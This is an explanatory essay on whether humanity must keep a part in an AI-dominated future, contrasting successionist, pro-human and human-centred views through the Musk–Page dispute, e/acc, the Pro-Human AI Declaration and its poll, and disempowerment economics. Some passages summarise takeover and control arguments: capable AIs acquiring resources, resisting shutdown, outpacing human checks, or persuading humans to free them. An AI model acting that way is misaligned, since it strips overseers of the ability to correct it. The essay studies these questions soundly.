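# Must humanity have a part in a future dominated by AI? Pro-human and human-centred views

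## The dispute over whether AI may replace humanity

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity as the leading form of life, even if humans die out. The opposing pro-human view holds that humanity should survive, do well and take a real part in the future, whatever other minds share it. People on both sides usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The two sides disagree partly about what such minds would be like and partly about what humans would owe to them, to one another and to themselves.

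The best-known episode in this dispute is a quarrel between two friends, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Larry Page, then chief executive of Google. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), they argued about AI at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed. Page eventually called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk's famous answer comes from a different account, *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), in which he replies "Well, yes, I am pro-human" and adds, with an expletive, that he likes humanity.

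Reports of this conversation disagree. Isaacson, Musk's biographer, places it at the 2013 birthday party and names no witness. Business Today's *Larry Page once wanted Elon Musk to inherit his billions* treats Isaacson's account as Musk's own recollection. Metz and colleagues, who place the conversation in 2015, interviewed two of the guests, but their article does not include the pro-human reply. The popular version combines the two accounts. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, quotes the combined version from Business Insider.

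Musk told the story in court in April 2026, in a lawsuit seeking more than $150 billion from Microsoft and OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded in 2015 and left in 2018. He told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him that name, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). He also testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as the AI survived, as quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. The story suited Musk's case, since it gave him a motive other than money for founding the company. But Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, also recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page had argued at the 2015 party that digital life was a natural and desirable step in cosmic evolution. So Page very probably did defend a view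 of this kind, but his exact words are much less certain, and the harshest, about extinction, come from Musk's testimony.

### What Page and Musk disagreed about

According to Isaacson, Page asked why a machine's consciousness, if a machine could have one, would not be just as valuable as a human's. This is a question about moral status, which a being has if it counts morally for its own sake. A dog has moral status, so someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog and not only its owner. Page assumed that some future machines would have moral status too. He also seems to have thought in terms of impartial value, which is counted the same no matter who enjoys it or who is judging. On this view, an hour of joy adds as much to the world in a machine as in a person, and a human and a machine should agree on the total.

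Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species, and people nearly always use the word as an accusation. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes the accusation against Musk as caring more about the human species than about a potentially sentient AI. By Isaacson's account, Musk accepted the label without shame. He was professing partiality, which means giving extra weight to those to whom one stands in a special relation, such as family or one's own kind. A father who feeds his own daughter first need not think that other children matter less in themselves. Much of the later argument depends on whether belonging to the same species is such a relation, or whether partiality to humans is just speciesism.

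Page's reasoning also has a gap. If machine minds were worth exactly as much as human ones, humans would be wrong to treat them as mere equipment. But it does not obviously follow that machines would do nothing wrong by displacing living people who would rather stay, just as the equal worth of two families does not entitle one to the other's house. Musk could have accepted everything Page said about consciousness and still objected to being replaced.

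### Machine heirs since 1863

The idea that people are building their own successors is older than the computer. In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *The Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. In *Darwin Among the Machines* he observed that machinery was developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected them to be better than people, free of jealousy, avarice and guilt, and expected man to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler presented this as no great hardship, since the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce, and people would probably be better off tame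 than wild. But he then called for immediate "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was no longer possible, human servitude had already begun.

Butler's tone makes it hard to tell how much of this he meant, and he kept changing his mind. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes a second letter, from 1865, in which he treated machines as extensions of the human body, and his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which they are closer to parasites. But the contented domestic animal of 1863 has outlasted these other images because it separates living well from having influence, which people tend to confuse. A dog can live very well and have no influence on where the household moves. The kindness Butler foresaw also depended on the machines still needing human help to reproduce.

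Taylor and Dorin follow the theme through the next ninety years, mostly in English-language writing, and find more fear than welcome. An 1879 essay by George Eliot touches on mass unemployment and on a human race decaying in mind and body. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", the robots come to despise their makers and rise against them. A minority took the prospect more calmly. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal wrote in 1929 that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end" and looked forward to people replacing more and more of their bodies with artificial parts. In John W. Campbell's 1932 story *The Last Evolution*, the last two humans console themselves that "the children of men still live", meaning the machines. People who speak of humanity's successors today still shift between altered humans like Bernal's and machines like Campbell's.

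Campbell's metaphor came back in robotics, and this time its author was not writing fiction. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University published *Mind Children* in 1988. In an article of the following year, which Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes, he announced, "cheerfully" by his own description, that humanity had entered its final century, and he offered suggestions for speeding its exit. The machines that would take over were "the children of our minds". The choice of word matters, because parents hope that their children will outlive them and do not call it a catastrophe when they do. (Parents do not usually expect the children to take the house while they are still living in it, either.)

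Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 as an online movement promoting ideas of this kind. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist who posts on X as Based Beff Jezos. He describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), and he wants people to help that drive along by developing advanced AI as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company.

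Members of e/acc have given different answers at different times about whether the movement is successionist. One of its websites professed "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure", in a passage reproduced in Astral Codex Ten. When someone asked Verdon in December 2022 whether the "light of consciousness" that e/acc wants to preserve might be something other than human, he agreed that it might, and said that he was working on moving it into inorganic matter. Yet an issue of the movement's newsletter plainly denies that e/acc wants to get rid of humans, and Tan has written that "e/acc is not 'replace humans with robots'". An openly hostile essay in Truthdig voices the suspicion that the denials are marketing. It seems at least as likely that a loose movement has attracted both people who simply want more technology and prosperity and people who would not mind if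 humans disappeared. An e/acc label in someone's profile is therefore weak evidence that they are a successionist.

### The symposium and the press

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "Worthy Successor", his term for an AI so impressive that humans would want it to replace them. He told the audience that humanity is currently a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and asked them to consider that it may not be the best carrier. Sigal Samuel, who attended for Vox, reports that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country where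 most people disagree with you".

The guests disagreed among themselves as well. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to remake the human species but hope to preserve some version of it. Others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that he looked forward to a merger of humans with AI, but conceded that not everyone would survive it. A researcher from a major AI company thought that humans need not survive, because the machines had learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

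Vox concludes that this view is no longer fringe and is becoming highly influential. The evidence is suggestive but rather thin. The organisers let Samuel in on condition that she name nobody except the keynote speakers, so her readers cannot check who said what. People also go to symposia out of curiosity, or to argue, as Carson did, and an employee's presence reveals little about their company.

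By early October 2025, the Wall Street Journal had published an essay by David A. Price about these people, whom he called the "cheerful apocalyptics". His most eminent example was Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who had received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in March 2025. Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether any parent would want a button for switching a child off. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton began by denying that there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He thought humanity's passing "would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* retold the essay under a headline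 that overstates it, since Sutton spoke on the record and expressed something closer to conditional tolerance than hope.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many people hold this view. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a long-standing critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that they are few but hold very influential positions. This is an insider's impression, but it is consistent with what Samuel saw in New York. It would also explain why a view that most people find repugnant gets so much attention, because a few hundred believers matter more if some of them build the systems.

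*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the view might spread because it relieves discomfort. People who follow AI progress and take its risks seriously are in an uncomfortable position, and they can feel better by coming to see the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may well be true of some of them, but it has no bearing on whether they are mistaken, since people can reach a true belief because it comforts them. Successionism is also a judgement about whether the replacement would be acceptable or good, which can't be established by forecasting that it is inevitable. A person can make that forecast while thinking the replacement would be the worst thing that could happen.

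### The question

One can reject successionism without believing that humans must stay in command. Shapira reports with alarm, in *Elon Musk's Insane Plan for Surviving AI Takeover*, that Musk himself said in a recent interview that humanity cannot expect to be "in charge" of AI for long, because humans will soon account for only one per cent of all intelligence. A human-centred view, on which human interests come first or humans must keep final authority over AI, makes a stronger claim than the pro-human view and needs its own arguments.

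The more modest pro-human view asks for humans to be participants whose choices make some real difference to what happens, even in a world where other minds are far more capable and make most of the decisions. A comfortable life with no say in what happens, like that of Butler's horse and dog, would not be enough. It is unclear how much difference human choices would have to make, and who "humanity" includes. Truthdig, for example, puts Musk on the same side as Page because his company Neuralink, which makes brain implants, aims to merge human brains with AI.

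Some of the disagreement would disappear if people knew what humanity's successors would be like. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he once thought the gap in values between Page and Musk was unbridgeable, but then found he could imagine futures that would put him on either side. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art, argue about politics and remember their human forebears fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Faggella and Verdon, who both prize consciousness, would presumably hate the second future as much as Musk would. The harder case is one in which the successors are conscious, live splendid lives and are wiser than any human has ever been. Would anything still be wrong with a future in which humans had no part, and if so, what?

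## What separates a pro-human view from a human-centred one

Writers on AI do not use "pro-human" and "human-centred" consistently. Musk called himself pro-human in a quarrel about extinction. Since then, a coalition that wants to restrict AI and an advocacy group that wants people to adopt it faster have both adopted the first label. Software designers call a product human-centred when it suits its users. Any sharp line between the two terms is therefore a stipulation, but a useful one, because people who agree that AI should not replace humanity often disagree about who should be in charge.

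### Four claims in "humans first"

The slogan "humans first" can mean at least four different things:

1. Humans count. Their lives, interests and wishes matter for their own sake.
2. Human interests win. When something is good for humans and bad for AIs, humans get priority.
3. Humans decide. People keep final authority over AIs and can overrule them.
4. Humans judge value from a human standpoint. They have no neutral place outside human concerns from which to work out what is good.

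Many people hold all four, but the last three do not follow from the first, and a person can hold any one of them without the other two. A judge in a custody case puts the child's interests first without letting the child decide the case. A benevolent superintelligence could govern humans in the same way, always putting their interests above those of AIs but never asking for their opinion. Humans could also have full command of AIs and still make sacrifices for them, as voters do for farm animals when they ban cramped cages and pay more for their eggs as a result.

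The claim that we can judge only from a human standpoint, a version of which the philosopher Bernard Williams defended, commits its holder to the least, although it sounds the most self-serving. A juror has only her own judgement to go on, but this does not make her biased towards herself. Someone judging from a human standpoint can likewise conclude that a machine's pain matters exactly as much as a person's. That conclusion is part of the cosmopolitan view, which holds that any mind able to have a good or bad life counts morally, whatever it is made of. The AI-safety researcher Nate Soares argues that this openness to minds unlike our own is itself a human value, which an AI would not automatically share.

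The claim that humans count is too weak to rule out successionism. Sutton or Faggella could accept it and still think that humanity's successors would count for more. A pro-human view therefore adds the aim of a future in which humans take part, but it does not rank human interests against those of machines, and it leaves open who makes the final decisions. A human-centred view adds that human interests take priority, or that humans make the final decisions, or both.

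A cosmopolitan can be pro-human without contradiction, because wanting a group to keep its place does not require ranking it above others. For example, people can campaign for the survival of Welsh without thinking it a better language than Spanish.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The word's most prominent political use so far is in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank on the risks of powerful technology that Tegmark founded and chairs, coordinated the project. According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the participants wrote the text over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans before announcing it on 4 March. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed. The signatories include Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security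 adviser Susan Rice, along with teachers, actors and evangelical Christians.

The Declaration has 33 principles in five groups, which deal with human control of AI, the spread of power and wealth, relationships and childhood, personal freedom, and the liability of AI companies. (Dawn gave the number as 34, perhaps because the accompanying poll asked about one principle twice.)

Most of these principles are neutral between the two views. Someone happy to share the government of the planet with AIs can still want companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal users, label machine-made content and pay for the harm they cause. A few principles are pro-human in the narrower sense. One forbids AI development that would irreversibly limit humanity's agency over its future, and another is that AI should empower its users and not enfeeble them, but neither requires humans to have final authority.

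The principles under the heading "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable" contain a very strong form of the claim that humans should decide. They require that humanity remain in control and choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. People should have the authority and capacity to understand, guide, forbid and override AI systems, and powerful systems must have an off-switch. The preamble adds that AI should serve humanity, "not the reverse", which leaves out the possibility that neither serves the other.

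The clause on personhood says that AI systems must never receive legal personhood and that developers should not design systems that would deserve it. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name, which is why a company usually is one and a dog is not. So refusing an AI legal personhood does not mean denying it moral status. The Declaration even seems to concede that an AI could deserve to be a person, since otherwise developers would have nothing to avoid. But the refusal has no exceptions. If a careless company built an AI that deserved personhood, the law would still have to refuse it, which comes close to saying that human interests take priority. Together, the personhood clause and the principles on control make the Declaration largely human-centred, despite its name.

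A signature on the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is weak evidence that the signer agrees with all of it. In the PDF edition, only the institute's name appears on the preamble, and the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, also supported the spirit of the principles, then issued its own statement with a different emphasis. It holds that work is essential to human dignity and that workers must have a say in when and how companies develop and deploy AI. In the pro-human view, taking part means having a say in decisions, and the unions are much more specific about this than most of the philosophers.

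### The poll behind the Declaration

The organisers say on the Declaration's website that Americans chose human control over speed by eight to one. The figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters reached through web panels on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 per cent. The pollsters weighted the answers by gender, race, education, year of birth, 2024 presidential vote and whether respondents passed attention checks. The published results do not name a polling firm, and the institute appears to have commissioned the survey itself.

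For the headline question, respondents had to choose between two paragraphs. The first described AI that serves people without replacing them and stays under human control, along with privacy rights, protection for children and accountability for companies. The second described fast progress, light rules and decisions by the market. Eighty per cent preferred the first, ten per cent preferred the second and ten per cent were unsure. Because each paragraph combined several issues, the results don't show which of them influenced people's choices. On a narrower question, 77 per cent chose human control, while 11 per cent chose more independence for AI for the sake of speed and scale. But neither question let respondents choose shared authority between humans and AIs, so the answers cannot separate pro-human respondents from human-centred ones.

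The pollsters also asked about each principle separately. At the end, they asked respondents which of two principles they supported more. The last column below apparently shows the share of such pairings that each principle won.

| Principle | Agree | Not sure | Disagree | Preferred in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity must remain in control of AI | 83% | 14% | 4% | 70% |
| Humans should be able to override AI | 85% | 13% | 2% | 66% |
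| No legal personhood for AI, and no AI that would deserve it | 70% | 17% | 13% | 48% |
| No superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | 69% | 24% | 9% | 43% |
| AI must not irreversibly reduce our agency over our future | 72% | 21% | 7% | 40% |
| Decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support | 66% | 24% | 10% | 30% |

On these numbers, the human-centred demand for control is more popular than the pro-human demand for agency over the future. It is also worded more briefly and plainly, which may explain some of the gap. The order of the questions also affected the answers. The pollsters asked twice, apparently by mistake, whether AI companies must be honest about what their systems can do. Agreement was 83 per cent the first time and 76 per cent 26 questions later, while strong disagreement rose from 1 to 8 per cent. Respondents were probably getting tired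 or irritable, so a difference of a few points between an early principle, such as the one on control, and a late one, such as the one on personhood, does not mean much.

More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that democratic support for decisions about AI ranked last of all 33 principles in the pairings, while human control ranked first. Perhaps respondents took democratic control for granted or distrust politicians. Either way, they cared more about having humans decide than about which humans did.

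Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, an independent survey, points in the same direction. It found that 72 per cent of US adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024, but that people were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves. So most Americans probably believe that humans should decide, at least about the AI they know. Few respondents to these surveys can have been thinking of conscious machines, and a person might well resent a program that rejects his mortgage application without having any view on whether a much wiser mind should get a vote.

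### Humanists of several kinds

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, had already defended human control at greater length, and more conditionally, in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. He argues that governments should forbid this combination, mainly by limiting computation, and encourage "tool AI", which may be extremely capable so long as it does not combine all three properties. His worked example caps training at 10²⁷ operations in total and running a system at 10²⁰ operations per second.

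Aguirre fears that AGI would harm people, but he also objects to the best outcomes, in which the machines would "think for us, plan for us, decide for us" and humans would be like spoiled children. This complaint is pro-human, since it is about humans losing their part in things while living very comfortably. His remedy is human-centred, because humans keep the authority and machines remain tools, but it need not be permanent. He allows that humanity may eventually choose to build more sovereign systems, which with luck would resemble "wise and powerful benefactors", once it has the science and the institutions to do so safely. It would have to choose deliberately and as a whole, because the choice could not be undone. The Declaration also lets humans delegate, but a standing power to override AI is hard to reconcile with an irreversible handover. Aguirre seems to see control as what humanity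 needs to make this one decision properly. He also does not think that only humans count, since he mentions in a footnote the moral risk of creating digital beings that can suffer.

According to Dawn, the institute's critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse it of doom-mongering that will slow innovation and help China. In *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, Siefring opposes it more politely and claims the word "pro-human" for his own side. He writes for the Alliance for the Future, which opposes heavy restrictions on AI. Siefring points out that the printing press, electricity and antibiotics all caused disruption and all increased what people could do. AI could likewise detect cancers earlier, or give a child in a struggling school the personal tuition that only rich families could afford before. He suggests judging a technology by whether its net effect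 expands health, knowledge, productivity and opportunity.

Siefring and the Declaration's supporters differ more on regulation than on philosophy. He too wants AI to remain a tool "ordered toward human ends", and he is confident that people can govern the tools they make. That confidence is reasonable for cancer screening but much less so for superintelligence, which his examples do not cover. His test also has a gap, because a population could be healthy, learned and prosperous while AIs made every important decision. He is pro-human in the sense that matters here if "opportunity" includes the opportunity to influence what happens. If it only means better jobs and schools, he would have no objection to people living like Butler's well-kept horse.

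The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is a letter of papal teaching "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI as a change to working life, as the factory was, as well as a puzzle about minds. In Catholic teaching, human dignity comes from God and does not depend on intelligence or usefulness, so a cleverer machine could not diminish it. This gives believers a very secure basis for the claim that humans count. It is less clear what the teaching implies about how to treat a conscious machine, or about who should hold authority over one.

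Sigal Samuel, who reported on the Worthy Successor symposium for Vox, favours a pluralist humanism that comes closest to being pro-human without being human-centred. She would welcome other kinds of minds but sees no duty to create them. This matters because successionists tend to move from the idea that machine minds would be valuable to the idea that humans are obliged to make way for them. A couple can believe that any child of theirs would have a wonderful life and still decide not to have one, without wronging anybody. Once a child exists, the parents owe it a great deal, and humans would presumably owe a conscious machine a great deal too. Her position therefore supports caution before such minds exist and hospitality afterwards, without assuming that human interests win or that humans must always decide.

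### Two test cases

Suppose that humans thrive for centuries because billions of conscious AIs work for them. The AIs obey every order and have no way to leave. A thoroughly human-centred person has nothing to complain of, since human interests win and humans decide. The pro-human aim is satisfied too, and this exposes a limit of the pro-human view, which is a view about what should become of humanity and does not by itself condemn slavery for others. But it does leave room for the condemnation. Someone who is both pro-human and cosmopolitan can call this future a moral disaster in which humans happen to do well. Someone who gives human interests absolute priority can object only where better treatment would cost humans nothing. (If human interests merely get some extra weight, enough misery among the AIs could still tip the balance.)

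Engineers might try to avoid the problem by building AIs that love to serve. This would remove the misery, though many people would find something ugly in designing a mind so that it never wants its freedom. The Declaration's supporters propose the neater solution of not building beings that deserve personhood. But Aguirre notes that no reliable theory of consciousness shows which physical systems can suffer, and that an AI's own reports about its feelings are probably unreliable too. A company could therefore break the rule without ever finding out. It could be sure of complying only by keeping well away from anything that might be conscious, and nobody knows how large that margin needs to be.

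Suppose that humans thrive as a small minority among AIs, everyone lives under the same constitution, and human votes sometimes change the result. We could expect roughly this world if Musk is right that humans will soon account for one per cent of all intelligence, and if the AIs are generous. Anyone who thinks that humans must have final authority has to reject it. A pro-human person can accept it, because humans are alive, doing well and taking part. A person who wants human interests to come first but does not care who governs can also accept it, provided the constitution puts those interests first.

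The word "sometimes" matters because if the AIs always voted as a block, the human vote would be only a formality. The constitution would also need a rule about copying, or an AI could make a million duplicates of itself just before an election. But these difficulties in designing a shared government give no reason to think that sharing is wrong in principle.

### Whether shared authority would last

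Defenders of human control can reply, drawing mostly on Aguirre, that such a society would not stay the way it began. Highly capable agents tend to acquire resources, resist being shut down and influence opinion, because these things help with almost any goal. Nobody knows how to make an AI care about people deeply and reliably. A superintelligence would also think too fast for humans to follow or check what it was doing. The human vote would then hold only as long as the AIs chose to honour it. They might, and Aguirre grants that a world full of powerful, uncontrolled AI could be good for humans to live in, but he adds that "it wouldn't be our world". Humans could also lose influence gradually without any AI breaking the rules.

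Aguirre compares humanity's position to that of the Neanderthals, who shared ice-age Europe with modern humans and died out about 40,000 years ago, at least partly because of them. The parallel is rather loose, because Neanderthals and modern humans had no common laws and nobody had tried to design modern humans to be considerate. In recorded history, small nations and minorities have often kept their rights beside much stronger neighbours, but usually because the stronger party had rivals, needed their cooperation or feared the trouble they could cause. A single superintelligence might have none of these reasons for restraint, although several might restrain one another.

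The reply also counts against a human veto, because if humans could not defend a vote against minds so much stronger than their own, they could hardly defend a veto. Aguirre accepts this. He thinks humans could not meaningfully control a superintelligence, and concludes that they should not build one. His argument is therefore against both commanding a superintelligence and sharing power with one, at least for now. It does not show that commanding one is safer, and someone who is pro-human but not human-centred can support a ban for the same reason.

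Where humans could still control AI, a better argument for beginning with control is that they can share authority later, but probably cannot get it back once they have shared it with a much stronger party. If an AI under human control does a job badly, its operators can switch it off and take the job back. If a majority of AIs turns out to be less fair than hoped, the human minority has no such remedy. This argument does not assume that humans matter more than machines. However, it only works if control lasts until humanity is ready to choose.

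Human control has drawbacks while it lasts. In practice, particular humans hold it, and Aguirre warns that AGI in the hands of a company or a government would concentrate power there. A single regime with an obedient superintelligence could meet the requirement that humans decide while nearly everyone else lost any part in the future. And if the AIs are conscious, they spend the years in which humanity keeps its options open in servitude, as in the first test case, except that humans have promised to review the arrangement. Anyone who defends human control only as a precaution needs to explain how long it may last and who would decide to end it. People who think humans ought to rule on principle don't need to set an end date, but they do have to defend that principle.

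## How large a part humans would have to play

A cat takes part in the life of a household, and so does the person who pays the mortgage. People who say that humanity should take part in the future could mean anything between the two. It helps to separate five levels:

1. Humans exist.
2. They live well, in good health and safety, and enjoy their lives.
3. They run their own lives, choosing their work, friends, beliefs and homes without a manager.
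4. They share in decisions about the whole, so that human choices make some real difference to what civilisation does.
5. They have the final say, and can overrule any other mind.

Each level usually builds on the earlier ones, though not always. A people can govern itself and still live in misery. The pro-human view asks for a share in decisions, and the stricter kind of human-centred view asks for the final say. (Whether anyone can aim at a target described this loosely is a separate worry.)

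Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set and reliably achieve attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion. If AIs held a human vote only when they already knew the result and had begun to act on it, the voters would have no real part in the decision. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A family may have no say in how the national grid works but still decide what to cook for dinner. Similarly, billions of people could keep control of their own lives while humanity lost control of where civilisation was going.

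### Where some imagined futures fall

Alexander's optimistic story in Astral Codex Ten, in which AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, gives humans a surprisingly small part. After a peaceful period together, most ordinary humans do not join the settlers but either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps, he suggests, because sexbots were more fun than real relationships. If they die out, they lose even the lowest level, survival, although nobody has killed them. If they stay, they may be comfortable and free, but AI factions run the politics of the galaxy. Alexander could imagine being on the side of this future, so he evidently does not consider a human share in decisions essential.

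Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, expects something like the version in which humans stay at home. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* he argues that if superintelligent AIs care about humanity even slightly, they will keep it alive and treat it well, because this will take almost none of their resources. Humans would probably do the same for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, if it was already there and they could preserve it safely and with few resources. With perfect technology, people could have any quality of life that their allotment of matter and energy allowed. But that allotment would be a tiny share of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach.

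In this future, people would live well and, most likely, run their own lives. They would have no say over the rest of the universe, and Nesov thinks this would eventually affect their own lives too. A given amount of matter can do only so much computing, so no human with a small share of it could ever grow into an equal of the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, when resources everywhere run down, a small share would also mean shorter lives or a smaller civilisation. He concludes that humanity would do better to wait, even for a thousand years, before creating a rival for the same resources.

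Commenters on the essay doubted that the sliver would be safe. One pointed out that the AIs would have to value humans within a narrow range. If they cared a little less, humans would lose the resources they live on, and if they cared a little more, humans would get a real share of power. Another repeated an analogy from the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. For AIs collecting all the sun's energy, leaving enough light for the Earth would be like a billionaire giving up a few dollars, but billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who wants them. In what appears to be his reply, Nesov says that humanity as a whole is unusually conspicuous and would take unusually few resources to save, and that philanthropists do pay for such things. But he also grants that a stingy enough superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet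 archives, and he would still count that as the future of humanity surviving.

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, wants humans to play a considerably larger part. For *My techno-optimism* (2023), he asked people for a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, the interstellar civilisation in Iain Banks's novels. Its humans are healthy and comfortable, and most live for about 400 years, apparently choosing to die because they get bored. Superintelligent machines called Minds run everything, and humans who do something important in the plot are usually acting for a Mind. Buterin concludes that these humans are pets, and that it is very hard to imagine a friendly world dominated by superintelligence in which humans would be anything else.

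Calling the Culture's humans "pets" is a little harsh, because, unlike pets, they run their own lives. Gavin Leech, whose critique of the Culture Buterin quotes, notes that they can order a Mind not to catch them if they fall off a cliff, and can leave to join an old-fashioned civilisation. But they have hardly any influence on what the Culture does. This seems to be Buterin's real complaint, because he asks for a future in which humans "retain meaningful agency over the world". Leech suspects that only a few people need to be needed so badly that they would give up the Culture's comforts.

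Buterin does not think humans could keep the final say either. In *Star Trek*, human officers give the orders and the ship's computer obeys, which he considers very unstable. The officers would know less than the computer and think less well, so a civilisation that let its computers act on their own would outperform one that insisted on human command. The computers might also persuade humans to free them. Buterin asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, and guesses that most adults could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

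Human wishes could also shape the whole future without humans making any of the decisions. In 2004 Yudkowsky described humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, so far as their wishes agreed. A superintelligence could take control of the world and use that control only to carry out these wishes. But people probably also want to make some of the decisions themselves. If they would still want this after reflection, the superintelligence can satisfy them only by handing some decisions back.

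### Growing richer and mattering less

People could live well and still have little weight in the economy, as a simple calculation with invented figures shows. The figures are not a forecast. If a human sector and an AI sector each earn 100 in the first year, and human income then grows by 2 per cent a year and AI income by 30 per cent, the human share of the total after *t* years is 1 / (1 + (1.30/1.02)^*t*).

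| Years | Human income | AI income | Human share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 110 | 371 | 23% |
| 10 | 122 | 1,379 | 8.1% |
| 15 | 135 | 5,119 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 149 | 19,005 | 0.8% |

After twenty years humans are 49 per cent richer, and they have not become poorer in any year. But they now receive less than 1 per cent of all income, so if spending decides what the economy produces, their wishes hardly affect it.

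Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this relative disempowerment in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Disempowerment is the loss of human influence over how the world goes, whether or not people still live well. In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth while their economic influence shrinks, and excellent growth figures may hide this loss. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy.

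The relative kind can turn into the absolute kind if AIs' demand for land, energy and raw materials raises their prices. Suppose that a household in the example at first spends 30 per cent of its income on these things, and that all other prices stay the same. Once their price exceeds about 2.6 times its starting level, the household can no longer afford what it originally bought, even with its 49 per cent rise in income. Such an increase is easy to imagine in an economy that has grown 96-fold.

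A low tax could prevent the poverty. In the twentieth year, a tax of 4.5 per cent on AI income would raise human income to ten times its original level. Humans would still have only about 5 per cent of the total, and restoring their share to half would require a tax of nearly 50 per cent. AIs that cared a little about people could therefore make them very rich at a cost the AIs would barely notice, as Nesov expects, without giving up any of their dominance.

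People can have political influence without much income. A poor citizen has as many votes as a rich one, and a constitution could reserve half the seats in parliament for humans however little they earned. Such a rule might not last, but a more basic problem is explaining why people who lived well should mind losing their influence at all.

### Reasons to want more than comfort

The best-known argument that a pleasant life can lack something important is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In this thought experiment, scientists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she is really floating in a tank. She chooses her experiences in advance, and once inside she does not know that they are unreal. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in. He thought we want to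 do things and not just feel as if we had, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have constructed.

Some people may refuse for other reasons, such as fear that the machine will break down or attachment to the life they have. Even taken at face value, the refusal gives people a reason to want real activities, but not necessarily a share in government. The Culture has plenty of real activities, such as climbing cliffs. The climb need not be spoiled because a Mind could get to the top faster, just as people went on playing chess after computers became far better at it. Nozick's argument therefore favours running one's own life over mere contentment, but someone could accept it and still be happy to let the Minds govern.

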